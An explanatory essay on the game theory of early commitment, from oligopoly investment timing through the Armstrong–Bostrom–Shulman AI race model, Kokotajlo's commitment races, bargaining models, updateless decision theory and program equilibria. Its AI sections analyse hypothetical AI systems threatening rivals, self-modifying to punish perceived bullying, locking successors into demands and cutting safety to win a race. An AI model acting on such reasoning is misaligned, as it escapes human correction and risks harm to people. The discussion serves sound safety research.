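Suppose that in the quantity game from the previous section, the price is now 12 + u minus the total number of units, where u is a demand shock that averages zero. A leader that commits before anyone knows u still does best by producing 6 units, and still earns 18 on average. If both firms wait until they know u, each produces (12 + u)/3 units and earns (12 + u)²/9, which averages 16 plus one ninth of the variance of u. Each firm gains from uncertainty when it waits, because it can sell more when the price is high and less when it is low.

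If its rival will wait, a firm should commit only when the variance of demand is below 18. If demand is equally likely to be above or below its average by a fixed amount, that amount has to be less than about 4.2. When the amount is 3, committing earns 18 and waiting earns 17. When it is 5, committing still earns 18, but waiting earns about 18.8.

If its rival has already committed, a firm is better off waiting, however small the uncertainty. Facing a fixed output of 6, it earns 9 if it also commits before learning u, and 9 plus a quarter of the variance of u if it waits. So one of two identical firms may commit while the other keeps its flexibility.

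Giovanni Maggi found the same pattern in a 1996 model of investment. Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, trace his result to the assumption that an early investment is in place immediately, as when a firm buys a factory instead of building one. They compare this with a case in which firms first decide when to invest, see each other's timing, and then choose how much to invest.

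In both cases, two risk-neutral firms can invest in equipment that lowers their production costs. They can do so before or after learning how strong demand is, but always choose their output afterwards. A firm that invests early will produce more later, which leads its rival to produce less. With one set of illustrative costs and no uncertainty, their formulas give a firm these profits:

| | Rival invests early | Rival waits |
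|---|---|---|
| **Firm invests early** | 1,101 | 1,171 |
| **Firm waits** | 1,065 | 1,148 |

Investing early is a dominant strategy, so both firms do it and earn 1,101, although they would earn 1,148 if both waited. An earlier paper, *Fighting over Uncertain Demand* (Dewit and Leahy, 1999), described this as a prisoner's dilemma in which firms over-invest.

It gradually breaks down as uncertainty grows. The thresholds below assume the same costs and are standard deviations of demand (how much it typically varies), scaled so that the average gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the initial cost per unit is 100.

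| Standard deviation of demand | Investment in place at once | Amount settled later |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 27 | Both invest early | Both invest early |
| About 27 to 34 | One invests early, one waits | Both invest early |
| About 34 to 40 | Both wait | Both invest early, or both wait |
| Above about 40 | Both wait | Both wait |

Firms invest early under greater uncertainty when they settle the amount later, because a rival that sees a firm waiting will then invest more. This suggests that committing in stages doesn't necessarily reduce the pressure to start early. Each firm commits partly to avoid becoming the follower, which Dewit and Leahy call defensive commitment. In a case they cite from the chemical industry, Kerr-McGee announced investment plans before Du Pont had finished expanding, and Du Pont had to revise its own plans.

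In the 1999 model, the firm with lower costs is willing to commit at higher levels of uncertainty than its rival. When the cost gap is large, only the low-cost firm invests early at middle levels of uncertainty.

Early investment can help or harm outsiders. It often lowers prices for consumers, so a firm that ignores them may commit too little as well as too much. Governments face a similar choice. Dewit and Leahy (2001), in *Rivalry in Uncertain Export Markets*, found that when uncertainty is very high, a country does better with an export subsidy it can adjust to demand than with an irrevocable one.

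### When more uncertainty brings investment forward

In most of these models, more uncertainty leads to more waiting. Mason and Weeds (2005) found an exception in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* They studied two risk-neutral firms that can each pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost to enter a market whose returns vary randomly over time. A firm without a rival would wait until returns reached a trigger level, which rises with volatility.

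With two firms, the first to invest can't wait for the time that would be best for it, because its rival would invest before then. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, it has to invest as soon as leading is worth as much as following. More uncertainty therefore brings the first investment forward if it raises the value of leading by more than the value of following.

This can happen when the second firm's entry benefits the first, as when a network becomes more useful as more firms join. The first firm gets this benefit at no extra cost if returns rise enough to draw the second firm in. Greater volatility raises the value of this prospect. It also raises the value of the second firm's option to wait, but under certain conditions the first effect is larger. Each firm then has more reason to be first, so the race starts earlier.

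The conditions are restrictive because the second firm's entry has to raise the first firm's returns, and in many markets it would lower them. In the paper's main illustration, where entry raises those returns by 10%, the trigger falls until volatility reaches about 1.75% and then rises. Solving the paper's equation with those values gives a total fall of only about 1%. Mason and Weeds argue that the conditions are plausible in practice but didn't test them against data.

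They also found a second way uncertainty can hasten investment. It can switch the equilibrium between the firms investing together and investing in turn, and the first investment may come sooner after the switch.

### When variance itself is attractive

In the worked inequality, a larger loss always makes committing less attractive. This isn't true in a winner-take-all contest, where losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little.

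Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the higher scorer. One agent is sure to score 12. The other can choose a safe plan that scores 10, or a risky plan that scores 14 or 2 with equal chances. The risky plan has a lower average score, 8, but it is worth 50 on average because it wins half the time, and the safe plan is worth nothing because it always loses. An agent that is behind should therefore take the gamble. If the rival were sure to score only 8, the safe plan would always win, and the same agent should avoid the risk.

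An agent with many competitors can benefit from more variance even when it isn't behind. If it always scores 10, and each of nine equally able rivals scores 11 or 9 by the toss of a coin, at least one rival will almost certainly score 11 and beat it.

The trailing agent's gamble works only if the front-runner doesn't copy it. If both take the same risk and get the same result, the gap between them doesn't change. An early, visible commitment gives the front-runner time to copy the gamble, so a trailing agent may prefer to keep its plan secret. In Chicken, by contrast, a commitment has no effect unless the other player sees it.

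A trailing agent may also have no gamble that could put it ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes deter its rivals from competing at all, depending on whether they can leapfrog it. The option of a high-variance strategy can therefore sustain a race that would otherwise end.

In the earlier inequality, contests tend to make s small, since a pre-empted agent may get nothing. They can also limit L, because an agent that would have lost anyway has little more to lose if its plan fails. In the original example, reducing L from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold for committing from 50% to 25%, though the harm to others may be as large as before.

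### A race to build AI

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI development in a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its system is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

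A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. A rival's safe win is therefore no better than a disaster for a team when e is 1, and as good as the team's own safe win when e is 0.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team leads the next by Δ. If the front-runner chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The runner-up then gets a payoff of almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the front-runner win, so overtaking is worthwhile if es is greater than Δ. To avoid being overtaken, the front-runner can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

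With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If e is 0.2 or less, it can be completely safe without tempting the runner-up to overtake. The threat of being overtaken can make the outcome dangerous even if the runner-up never takes the gamble.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, especially when cutting safety matters more than skill in determining who wins. They found that information can increase it too. Suppose two teams have complete enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the teams know when the race is close, and a close race is more dangerous.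 The average lead is one third, so average safety falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

Waiting can help an agent avoid a bad commitment if it learns more about whether its plan is safe. But if it learns how close its rivals are, it may commit to a riskier plan.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't estimates of real risks. The teams choose their safety levels once, and can't pause to test a system or revise their plans. The first team to finish takes everything, and safety work always slows a team down, although in practice some of it might also make a system more useful. The model has no regulators, customers or binding agreements between teams. It also counts a disaster only as a payoff of zero for the teams, so harm to people outside the race doesn't affect how much risk the teams accept.

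## What happens when several agents try to commit first?

In the leader-follower model, only one player can commit. If both can, each wants to commit first, and both may commit sooner than is good for either of them. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) called this situation a commitment race and argued that advanced AI systems could end up in one. He acknowledged that people had been thinking about versions of the problem since 2009.

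### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument is about agents that choose their actions entirely by the consequences they expect. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, a narrower use of the word than in moral philosophy. Such an agent ignores history, so if a rival has deliberately made resistance more harmful to the agent, it compares the options it has now and gives no weight to the rival's past behaviour.

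An agent like this will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually limits both tendencies. For example, a child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect the bully to come back. Kokotajlo's next premise is that this concern is too weak a limit when the stakes are very high or few others will learn what happened.

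When the agent that commits first can largely control what the others do, each agent has a reason to commit early. Each also has a reason to wait, because it could learn more before committing. Kokotajlo claims that the first reason will push agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. They would all benefit from thinking for longer, but each benefits from committing while it still knows little. If two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, those commitments may clash, and neither agent can then back out.

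In Kokotajlo's usage, whether an agent commits "first" depends on which of the others' commitments it knows about when it chooses, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others in its own order and makes choices along the way. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken in which Alice sees her opponent's move before making her own, yet is the leader because the opponent can predict her perfectly. Before moving, the opponent works out how Alice would respond. The opponent yields if she would insist no matter what, and insists if she would yield to an opponent who insists.

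An agent can become a follower just by reasoning about a rival. If it works out what the rival has committed to before it settles its own policy, it will adapt to that commitment. It may therefore prefer to commit before it studies its rivals, even though that is when it is least able to judge whether the commitment is a good one.

### Two ideas of a fair demand

Commitments can clash even when neither agent wants to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

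Both solutions are standard proposals for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Standards of fairness can differ a lot. Suppose A and B could each gain up to 10 from a deal. B can have the full 10 as long as A takes no more than 5, but beyond that, each extra unit for A reduces B's gain by 2. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7. If B follows the Nash solution and A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, B will ask for 10 and think this reasonable, but A will see the demand as 50% above B's fair share and punish it.

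### A blind commitment stage in Chicken

We can see how much agents can lose in a commitment race by adding a stage to the game of Chicken from the first section. In that game, a driver gets 4 for insisting alone and 1 for yielding to a driver who insists, and each driver gets −10 if they collide.

Before playing, each driver now decides whether to commit irreversibly to insisting or to wait, without seeing what the other decides. Both decisions then become visible. If only one driver has committed, the other yields. If neither has, they play the random equilibrium, which is worth about 1.85 to each of them. The new stage therefore has these payoffs:

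| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1.85, 1.85 | 1, 4 |
| **A commits** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

This is another game of Chicken, with waiting in place of yielding. If the other driver commits with probability c, then on average committing earns 4(1 − c) − 10c = 4 − 14c and waiting earns c + (24/13)(1 − c). These are equal when c = 28/171, or about 16%.

Both drivers commit, and collide, with probability (28/171)², or about 2.7%. About 70% of the time they both wait and then face the original 2.4% chance of a collision, which adds another 1.7 percentage points. The total risk of a collision therefore rises from 2.4% to about 4.3%. When both drivers can commit, each one's expected payoff falls from 1.85 to 292/171, or about 1.71, whereas a driver who alone can commit gets 4.

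More chances to commit make things worse. With ten blind stages in a row, where the drivers move on to the next only if neither has committed, the expected payoff falls to about 1.10 and the risk of a collision rises to about 11%. As the number of stages grows, these figures approach 1 and 12%. A driver who yields to a committed opponent also gets a payoff of 1, so the expected gain from trying to lead shrinks toward zero. The firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's model lost their gains from waiting in a similar way.

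The calculation assumes that the drivers are identical and care only about their average payoffs. It also assumes that nobody can withdraw a commitment, that each driver sees and believes the other's commitment before acting, and that a driver who has waited always yields to one who has committed. The size of the loss also depends on the payoffs. If each driver loses 100 instead of 10 in a collision, each commits only about 2% of the time. The risk of a collision still roughly doubles, from about 0.04% to 0.07%.

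There are also two equilibria in which one driver commits and gets 4 while the other waits and gets 1, with no collisions. Identical drivers who can't communicate have no way to settle who should commit unless they share a convention, like the understanding about ownership in Myerson's game.

### Two AIs that each demand 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gave a similar example in 2026. Two AIs are negotiating over a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done.

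An obvious remedy is for each AI to commit to 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this may not work, because an AI might keep its commitment unconditional if it expects others to make high demands once they see it will back down.

Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither AI has an escape clause, they fight and both get nothing. If both have one, they notice the clash and split the resource equally. If only one has a clause, it backs down and gets 40, while the other gets 60. Each AI therefore does better with a clause if the other has none (40 rather than 0), and better without one if the other has a clause (60 rather than 50). So choosing whether to include a clause is itself a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each AI leaves out the clause 20% of the time, they fight 4% of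 the time, and each gets 48 on average.

The escape clause still helps, because two AIs that both made unconditional demands for 60% would always fight. But the clause can't remove the risk of a fight while each AI would rather that only the other had one. The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. A later section covers these, along with protocols that delay commitments.

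### What bargaining theory predicts

Economists have studied the same problem since Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's ideas into a formal model in 1982. In his model, two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and, if so, what share to demand. If their demands are incompatible, each can stick to its demand or take a penalty for backing down and accept the other's offer. Neither knows its penalty when it makes its demand, and each later learns only its own. An attempt therefore succeeds only if the penalty turns out to be high enough.

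Crawford showed that bargainers in this position may fail to agree. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that when a high exit cost is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. This is more surprising, because weak commitments might seem harmless if the bargainers can usually back out.

A simplified version shows why they aren't. Two bargainers must divide 100, and each can attempt to commit to a demand of 60. Each attempt sticks with probability q. If neither attempt sticks, the bargainers get 50 each. If only one sticks, the bargainer who made it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both stick, neither bargainer gets anything.

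Suppose A expects B to make an attempt. If A also makes one, it gains 10 when its own sticks and B's doesn't, which has probability q(1 − q). It loses 40 when both stick, which has probability q². When q is 10%, the average gain is 0.9 and the average loss is 0.4, so A should make the attempt. The same reasoning applies to B, so 1% of the time both attempts stick and they end up with nothing. When q is 50%, the average gain is 2.5 and the average loss is 10, so A is better off letting B try alone. In this example, when q is below 20%, the chance of both getting stuck is too small to deter either of them.

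Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in 2008, in a model where attempting a commitment has a small cost. If attempts never fail, there are three possible outcomes. In two of them, one bargainer takes everything, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. But if attempts succeed with a probability q below 1, the only possible outcome is that both bargainers try to commit, and conflict occurs with probability q².

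Making a commitment device slightly unreliable can make conflict more likely. Suppose bargainer B tries to commit to demanding everything. If B's commitment is certain to stick, A gets nothing whatever it does, so it gives way and saves the small cost of attempting its own commitment. But if B's attempt might fail, A has a reason to try too, because its own attempt might be the only one to succeed. Conflict occurs when both succeed. Suppose that the bargainers share 100 equally when both attempts fail. If each attempt works half the time, conflict occurs 25% of the time and each bargainer averages 37.5, before costs. If each works 90% of the time, conflict occurs 81% of the time and each averages only 9.5.

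These results depend on what the bargainers know and when they can commit. In Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model, the penalty for backing down from a commitment is known from the start and rises with the size of the concession, and the bargainers reach an efficient agreement. *Tough Negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies durable commitments. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) uses a model with no fixed end date and finds that the players either agree at once or make incompatible demands until, after a delay, one of them concedes and takes the penalty.

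In Dutta's model, a player's ability to commit depends on what the other player demands. A moderate demand leaves the opponent with an acceptable way to back down, which weakens her commitment. An extreme demand gives her little reason to back down, so she holds out. Players therefore have a reason to moderate their demands. They lack this reason in the simplified game above, where the chance that a commitment holds is the same whatever the other side demands.

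With more than two players, efficiency also depends on the decision rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses negotiations in which each player can declare that it will reject any proposal that gives it less than a chosen amount. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If agreement requires unanimity, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. Under any majority rule, including one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient. The other players can then outvote anyone who demands too much.

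### Would capable agents avoid the race?

An obvious objection is that agents intelligent enough to make such commitments would also foresee the consequences. Kokotajlo replied that an agent in a race commits before it has done all the thinking it is capable of. Becoming more intelligent later doesn't help if it has already bound itself. Another objection he considered was that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments about urgency, and so be too incompetent to do any harm. He hoped this was true but didn't think anyone should count on it.

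In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto gives another reason to doubt that intelligence is enough to avoid conflict. Some tasks, like beating a human at Go, don't get harder as agents improve, but others, like beating a copy of yourself, do. Soto thinks bargaining is closer to the second kind. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but they can also find cleverer ways to get a larger share. Expecting them to reliably avoid conflict requires the additional assumption that the first ability grows much faster than the second.

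People have also faced these incentives for a long time, yet costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo responded that AI systems may differ from people. They could bind themselves by changing their code, and others might find their commitments easier to believe. They might also care less about their reputations, and some might be hard to retaliate against. He added that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially where no authority restrains them.

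How much weight this deserves depends largely on whether AI systems can verify each other's commitments. When Hammond and colleagues wrote, code inspection did not yet make that possible in practice. Kokotajlo's argument also applies only to agents that are consequentialists in his narrow sense, and an AI system might not be one. He wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

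### Updateless agents

Some decision theorists have hoped that agents could avoid the problem by being updateless. An updateless agent always follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

The standard example involves a fair coin and a predictor who can reliably tell what you would do. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying just costs you $100, so an agent that reconsiders at that point will refuse. The predictor knows this, so the agent gets nothing on tails either. An updateless agent pays on heads because that was the better policy before the toss.

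Such an agent gets the benefits of commitment without binding itself in a separate step. In the game between Alice and the predictor, an updateless Alice insists even after seeing the predictor insist, because having this policy makes the predictor yield in the first place.

An agent like this might have no reason to race to commit first, or to avoid learning about its rivals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a related decision theory, argued in a comment on Soto's essay that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, because it reacts to new information the way its past self would have wanted, so learning can't lead it to act against its earlier plans.

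Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but objects that they must decide in advance which of their actions will depend on what they learn. If Alice lets her action depend on her opponent's, she can avoid a collision, but her opponent can exploit this. If she doesn't, she can't be exploited this way, but she may collide. Soto argues that no rule gives the right answer in every case, and that the answer depends on the agent's prior, meaning the beliefs it starts with.

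With Macé and colleagues' payoffs, Alice gets 0 if only her opponent yields, −1 if only she yields, and −10 if neither does. Suppose that with probability p her opponent is a "crazy" type that insists whatever her policy is. Otherwise, it predicts her policy and responds in its own best interest. Always insisting gets her −10p on average. A policy of yielding to an opponent who insists gets her −1, because both types will then insist. Alice should therefore always insist if p is below 10%.

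Suppose two updateless agents meet, and each believes there is less than a 10% chance that the other will insist unconditionally. Always insisting is the best policy according to each agent's prior, so both adopt it. Neither yields, and they end up in the conflict that both thought unlikely.

Updatelessness may also make the race to commit happen earlier instead of ending it. Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which agents have strong incentives to do as soon as possible. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise treats resolving to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. An agent that makes this resolution early will act on a prior it formed when it knew very little.

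One commenter on Soto's essay proposed a compromise, in which an agent updates on the results of its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information, and that other agents might not be willing to give up the advantages of ignoring both. He still thought it very probable that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, but for reasons that depend on the heuristics and values agents happen to have, not on decision theory.

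### Changing one's mind about the starting point

An early commitment can also go wrong because the agent has never thought of some possibility. Macé and colleagues developed "open-minded" updatelessness for this case. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy still available under that revised prior.

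In their example, Alice doesn't initially know that crazy opponents exist. She expects her opponent to yield if her policy is to insist. When the opponent insists instead, it occurs to her that the opponent might be crazy. A closed-minded Alice would ignore this possibility and crash, but an open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have thought such opponents were at the outset, and yields if her answer is more than 10%.

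A normal opponent can exploit this. It can predict that Alice will change her mind if she sees it insist, so it insists, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues proved that in general an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They also defined a version that stays closed-minded whenever changing its policy would make it exploitable, but they prefer the one that follows the revised prior.

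If Alice decides that 30% of opponents are crazy, she does better in this example by being open-minded. She then loses 1 on average, even though every normal opponent exploits her. If she is closed-minded, she loses 3 on average because she crashes into every crazy opponent. But this result depends on how Alice sets her new prior, and Macé and colleagues don't offer a complete method for doing that. They also note that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded if others would respond differently, for example because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. That would bring back the incentive to commit early.

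Soto argued that open-mindedness doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and holding firm, and only helps identify which partial commitments look safest given what we know now. One commenter replied that an open-minded agent can take into account any specific reason to think staying open-minded would be harmful. The commenter thought it would be arbitrary to stop being open-minded without such a reason. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) also defended the approach.

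### Deciding at leisure, without looking

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) challenged the idea that agents have to hurry. It considers agents that influence each other only by simulating one another. Its author argued that such an agent needs to commit only before it reads the other's commitment, or before its reasoning takes too much computation for the other to simulate. It can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't look at the other's commitment.

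Two agents that commit without looking may still make incompatible demands, so the author proposed graduated penalties. Suppose both agents commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying anything the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. The first penalty reduces both shares to 49%. Each agent is now 2 points short and destroys another 1%, which increases both shortfalls and triggers further penalties. The shares settle at 47% each, so the agents lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

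The second penalty is there to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other would ask for only 30%. If the other asked for more, the agent would still get 49%, the same as if it had demanded less.

This works less well the more the demands overlap. If both agents demand 60% and apply the same rule, each gets only 20% of the pie, and if both demand about 67%, each gets nothing. The author expected superintelligent agents to predict each other well enough to avoid large overlaps, but agents with different ideas of fairness might not.

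Within days, the author became less confident. On 13 April, they put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced by it without meaning to. By 16 April, they had found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it gives in to any opponent that bound itself rigidly before realising that the exception would exist. This would save the agent from a damaging clash with such opponents. It also wouldn't encourage opponents to bind themselves rigidly, since the exception excludes those who knew about it. But if agents reason this way, those that bind themselves early and in ignorance will win after all, and agents will again race to commit first. The author still thought that graduated penalties might stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

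A commenter on the essay argued that agents should refuse unfair offers even from an opponent that can no longer change its mind, because the opponent might not have committed itself if it had expected refusal. The author conceded that this might be a better explanation of why commitment races would end fairly, but was no longer sure that the races would end that way.

Refusal can have this effect without being certain. Suppose A demands 60 out of 100 and B thinks 50 is fair. If B accepts with a probability just below 5/6, A gets slightly less than 50 on average and would have done better to ask for 50. Some people refuse at their own expense, like the few followers who punished leaders in Huck and Müller's experiment.

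But if A sincerely believes that 60 is fair and won't ask for less, B's policy wastes the whole 100 about one time in six. B then gets about 33 on average, instead of the 40 it would get by always accepting. The policy also deters only agents that expect it before they commit. If A bound itself without considering how B would respond, B's refusal comes too late to change A's demand.

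## What makes an AI agent's commitment credible?

The argument about commitment races assumes that agents can see one another's commitments and have good reason to believe them. People use contracts, bets and reputations to make their commitments believable. AI agents may have other means, such as letting an opponent read their code or handing a decision to a program that nobody can stop. To judge any of these devices, an opponent needs to know what the device binds, how to check it and who could still undo it.

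| Device | What it binds | Who can check it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable source code | The program's action for every input | Anyone who can read the code and confirm that it is the code running | Anyone who can replace the code after the inspection |
| Delegate with auditable instructions | The delegate, if it obeys | An auditor, or an opponent who sees the instructions | The delegate by disobeying, or its employer by sending new instructions |
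| Smart contract (a program on a blockchain) | The money and moves the contract controls | Anyone, on most blockchains | Nobody, unless the code allows changes |
| Escrow | The money the parties deposit | Both parties | Whoever decides when to release the money |
| Automation without human override | The action it controls, such as a launch | Often only its owner | Its owner beforehand, but nobody once something triggers it |

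Publishing an agent's code does not fully bind the agent. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that commitments made through code are problematic when opponents can't inspect all of it or when someone can modify it after the inspection. An opponent therefore needs a copy of the code to read and evidence of which program will be running when the agent makes its decision.

A delegate's instructions raise a similar problem if they are secret. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) note that economists have disagreed about whether secret delegation can change the outcome of a game. An auditor can reveal the instructions, but then both sides have to trust the auditor. *Conditional Recall* cites work showing that an auctioneer who can profit from private information may also need a commitment device.

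### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which two players simultaneously submit programs instead of actions. Each program receives the other's source code as input and chooses an action for its owner. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, two friendly players get 30 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and a lone aggressor gets 50 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose both players submit a program, often called CliqueBot, that is friendly if the other program is an exact copy of it and aggressive otherwise. The two programs match, so both players get 30. A player who submits anything else faces an aggressive opponent and gets at most 20, so neither has a reason to switch.

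CliqueBot works where an unconditional commitment to cooperate fails, because a player can't change its own program without also changing how the other program responds.

Two programs that are always aggressive also form an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every Nash equilibrium without randomisation remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on a pair of programs that cooperate.

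CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own, which is a stricter condition than cooperation requires. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes CliqueBot in C++ and the other in Python, the two programs will defect against each other, even though they follow the same rule.

A program can instead simulate the other program to see what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the simulation and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does.

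When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one reaches the ε case and is friendly. Every program above it in the chain is then friendly too. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. The drawback is that the program is occasionally friendly to an aggressive opponent. That opponent earns 20 + 30ε on average, or 21.5 when ε is 5%, which is still less than the 30 it would get by being friendly. Aggression earns more only if ε is above one third. With three players, each simulation can start two more, so the number of simulations may grow without end.

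### Programs that prove things about each other

Another approach is to look for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do. The best-known program of this kind is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system never proves anything false.

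When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each copy will be friendly only if it can prove that the other will be. The copies can avoid an endless chain of proofs because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself.

If there is a short enough proof that both copies are friendly, both copies will find it and be friendly. The proof system can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies are friendly. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still works when the programs can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough.

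CupodBot reverses DupocBot's burden of proof and is friendly unless it can prove that its opponent will be aggressive. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two meet. Swapping the two actions everywhere in one program gives the other, so in the paper's proof system they must choose opposite actions. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it must be the aggressive one. With the payoffs above, it gets 50 and CupodBot gets 0. An agent that trusts others until it has proof against them can therefore lose badly, even to a program that would have been friendly if it had found a proof that the agent would be friendly too.

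### Giving up options

Players can also commit without revealing any code. In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studied games with two stages. First, each player can give up some of its actions. Then both players see which actions remain and choose from them.

Giving up an action can help a player when the action is tempting and makes the other player defensive. In an example from *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022), player 1 has a dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. If player 1 gives up that strategy, player 2's best response changes and each player gets 2.

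The power to give up actions doesn't help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where giving up aggression commits a player to being friendly whatever the other does. If both players planned to give it up, each would gain by keeping it. However, Renou found that when the game is repeated a fixed number of times, this power can lead to an efficient outcome.

The number of rounds of commitment can also matter. Ishii describes a larger game in which a single round gets the players at most 2 each, unless they choose their commitments at random. With four rounds, they can reach 9 and 10 by taking turns giving up tempting actions, each only after seeing the other's last step. In the previous section's version of Chicken, extra rounds made both drivers worse off because each commitment was an attempt to claim the prize without seeing the other's commitment.

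### Commitments that depend on commitments

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each promise to sell a product for $500 but to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite of what the first does, no outcome fits both commitments.

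Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment device instead of on the action it produces. They give the example of a divorcing couple, each of whom can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer is friendly if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer, and aggressive otherwise. Each spouse can also appear without a lawyer and choose an action.

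With our payoffs, a spouse facing a flexible lawyer gets 30 by hiring a flexible lawyer and 20 by hiring a tough one. A spouse who appears alone against that lawyer gets 20 by being aggressive and 0 by being friendly. Hiring a flexible lawyer does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. Each lawyer must be able to tell the other's type, but the two don't need to be identical, as copies of CliqueBot do.

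Kalai and colleagues then prove more generally that, in two-player games, a suitable set of commitment devices can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The commitments are voluntary, so each player can still choose to play the original game.

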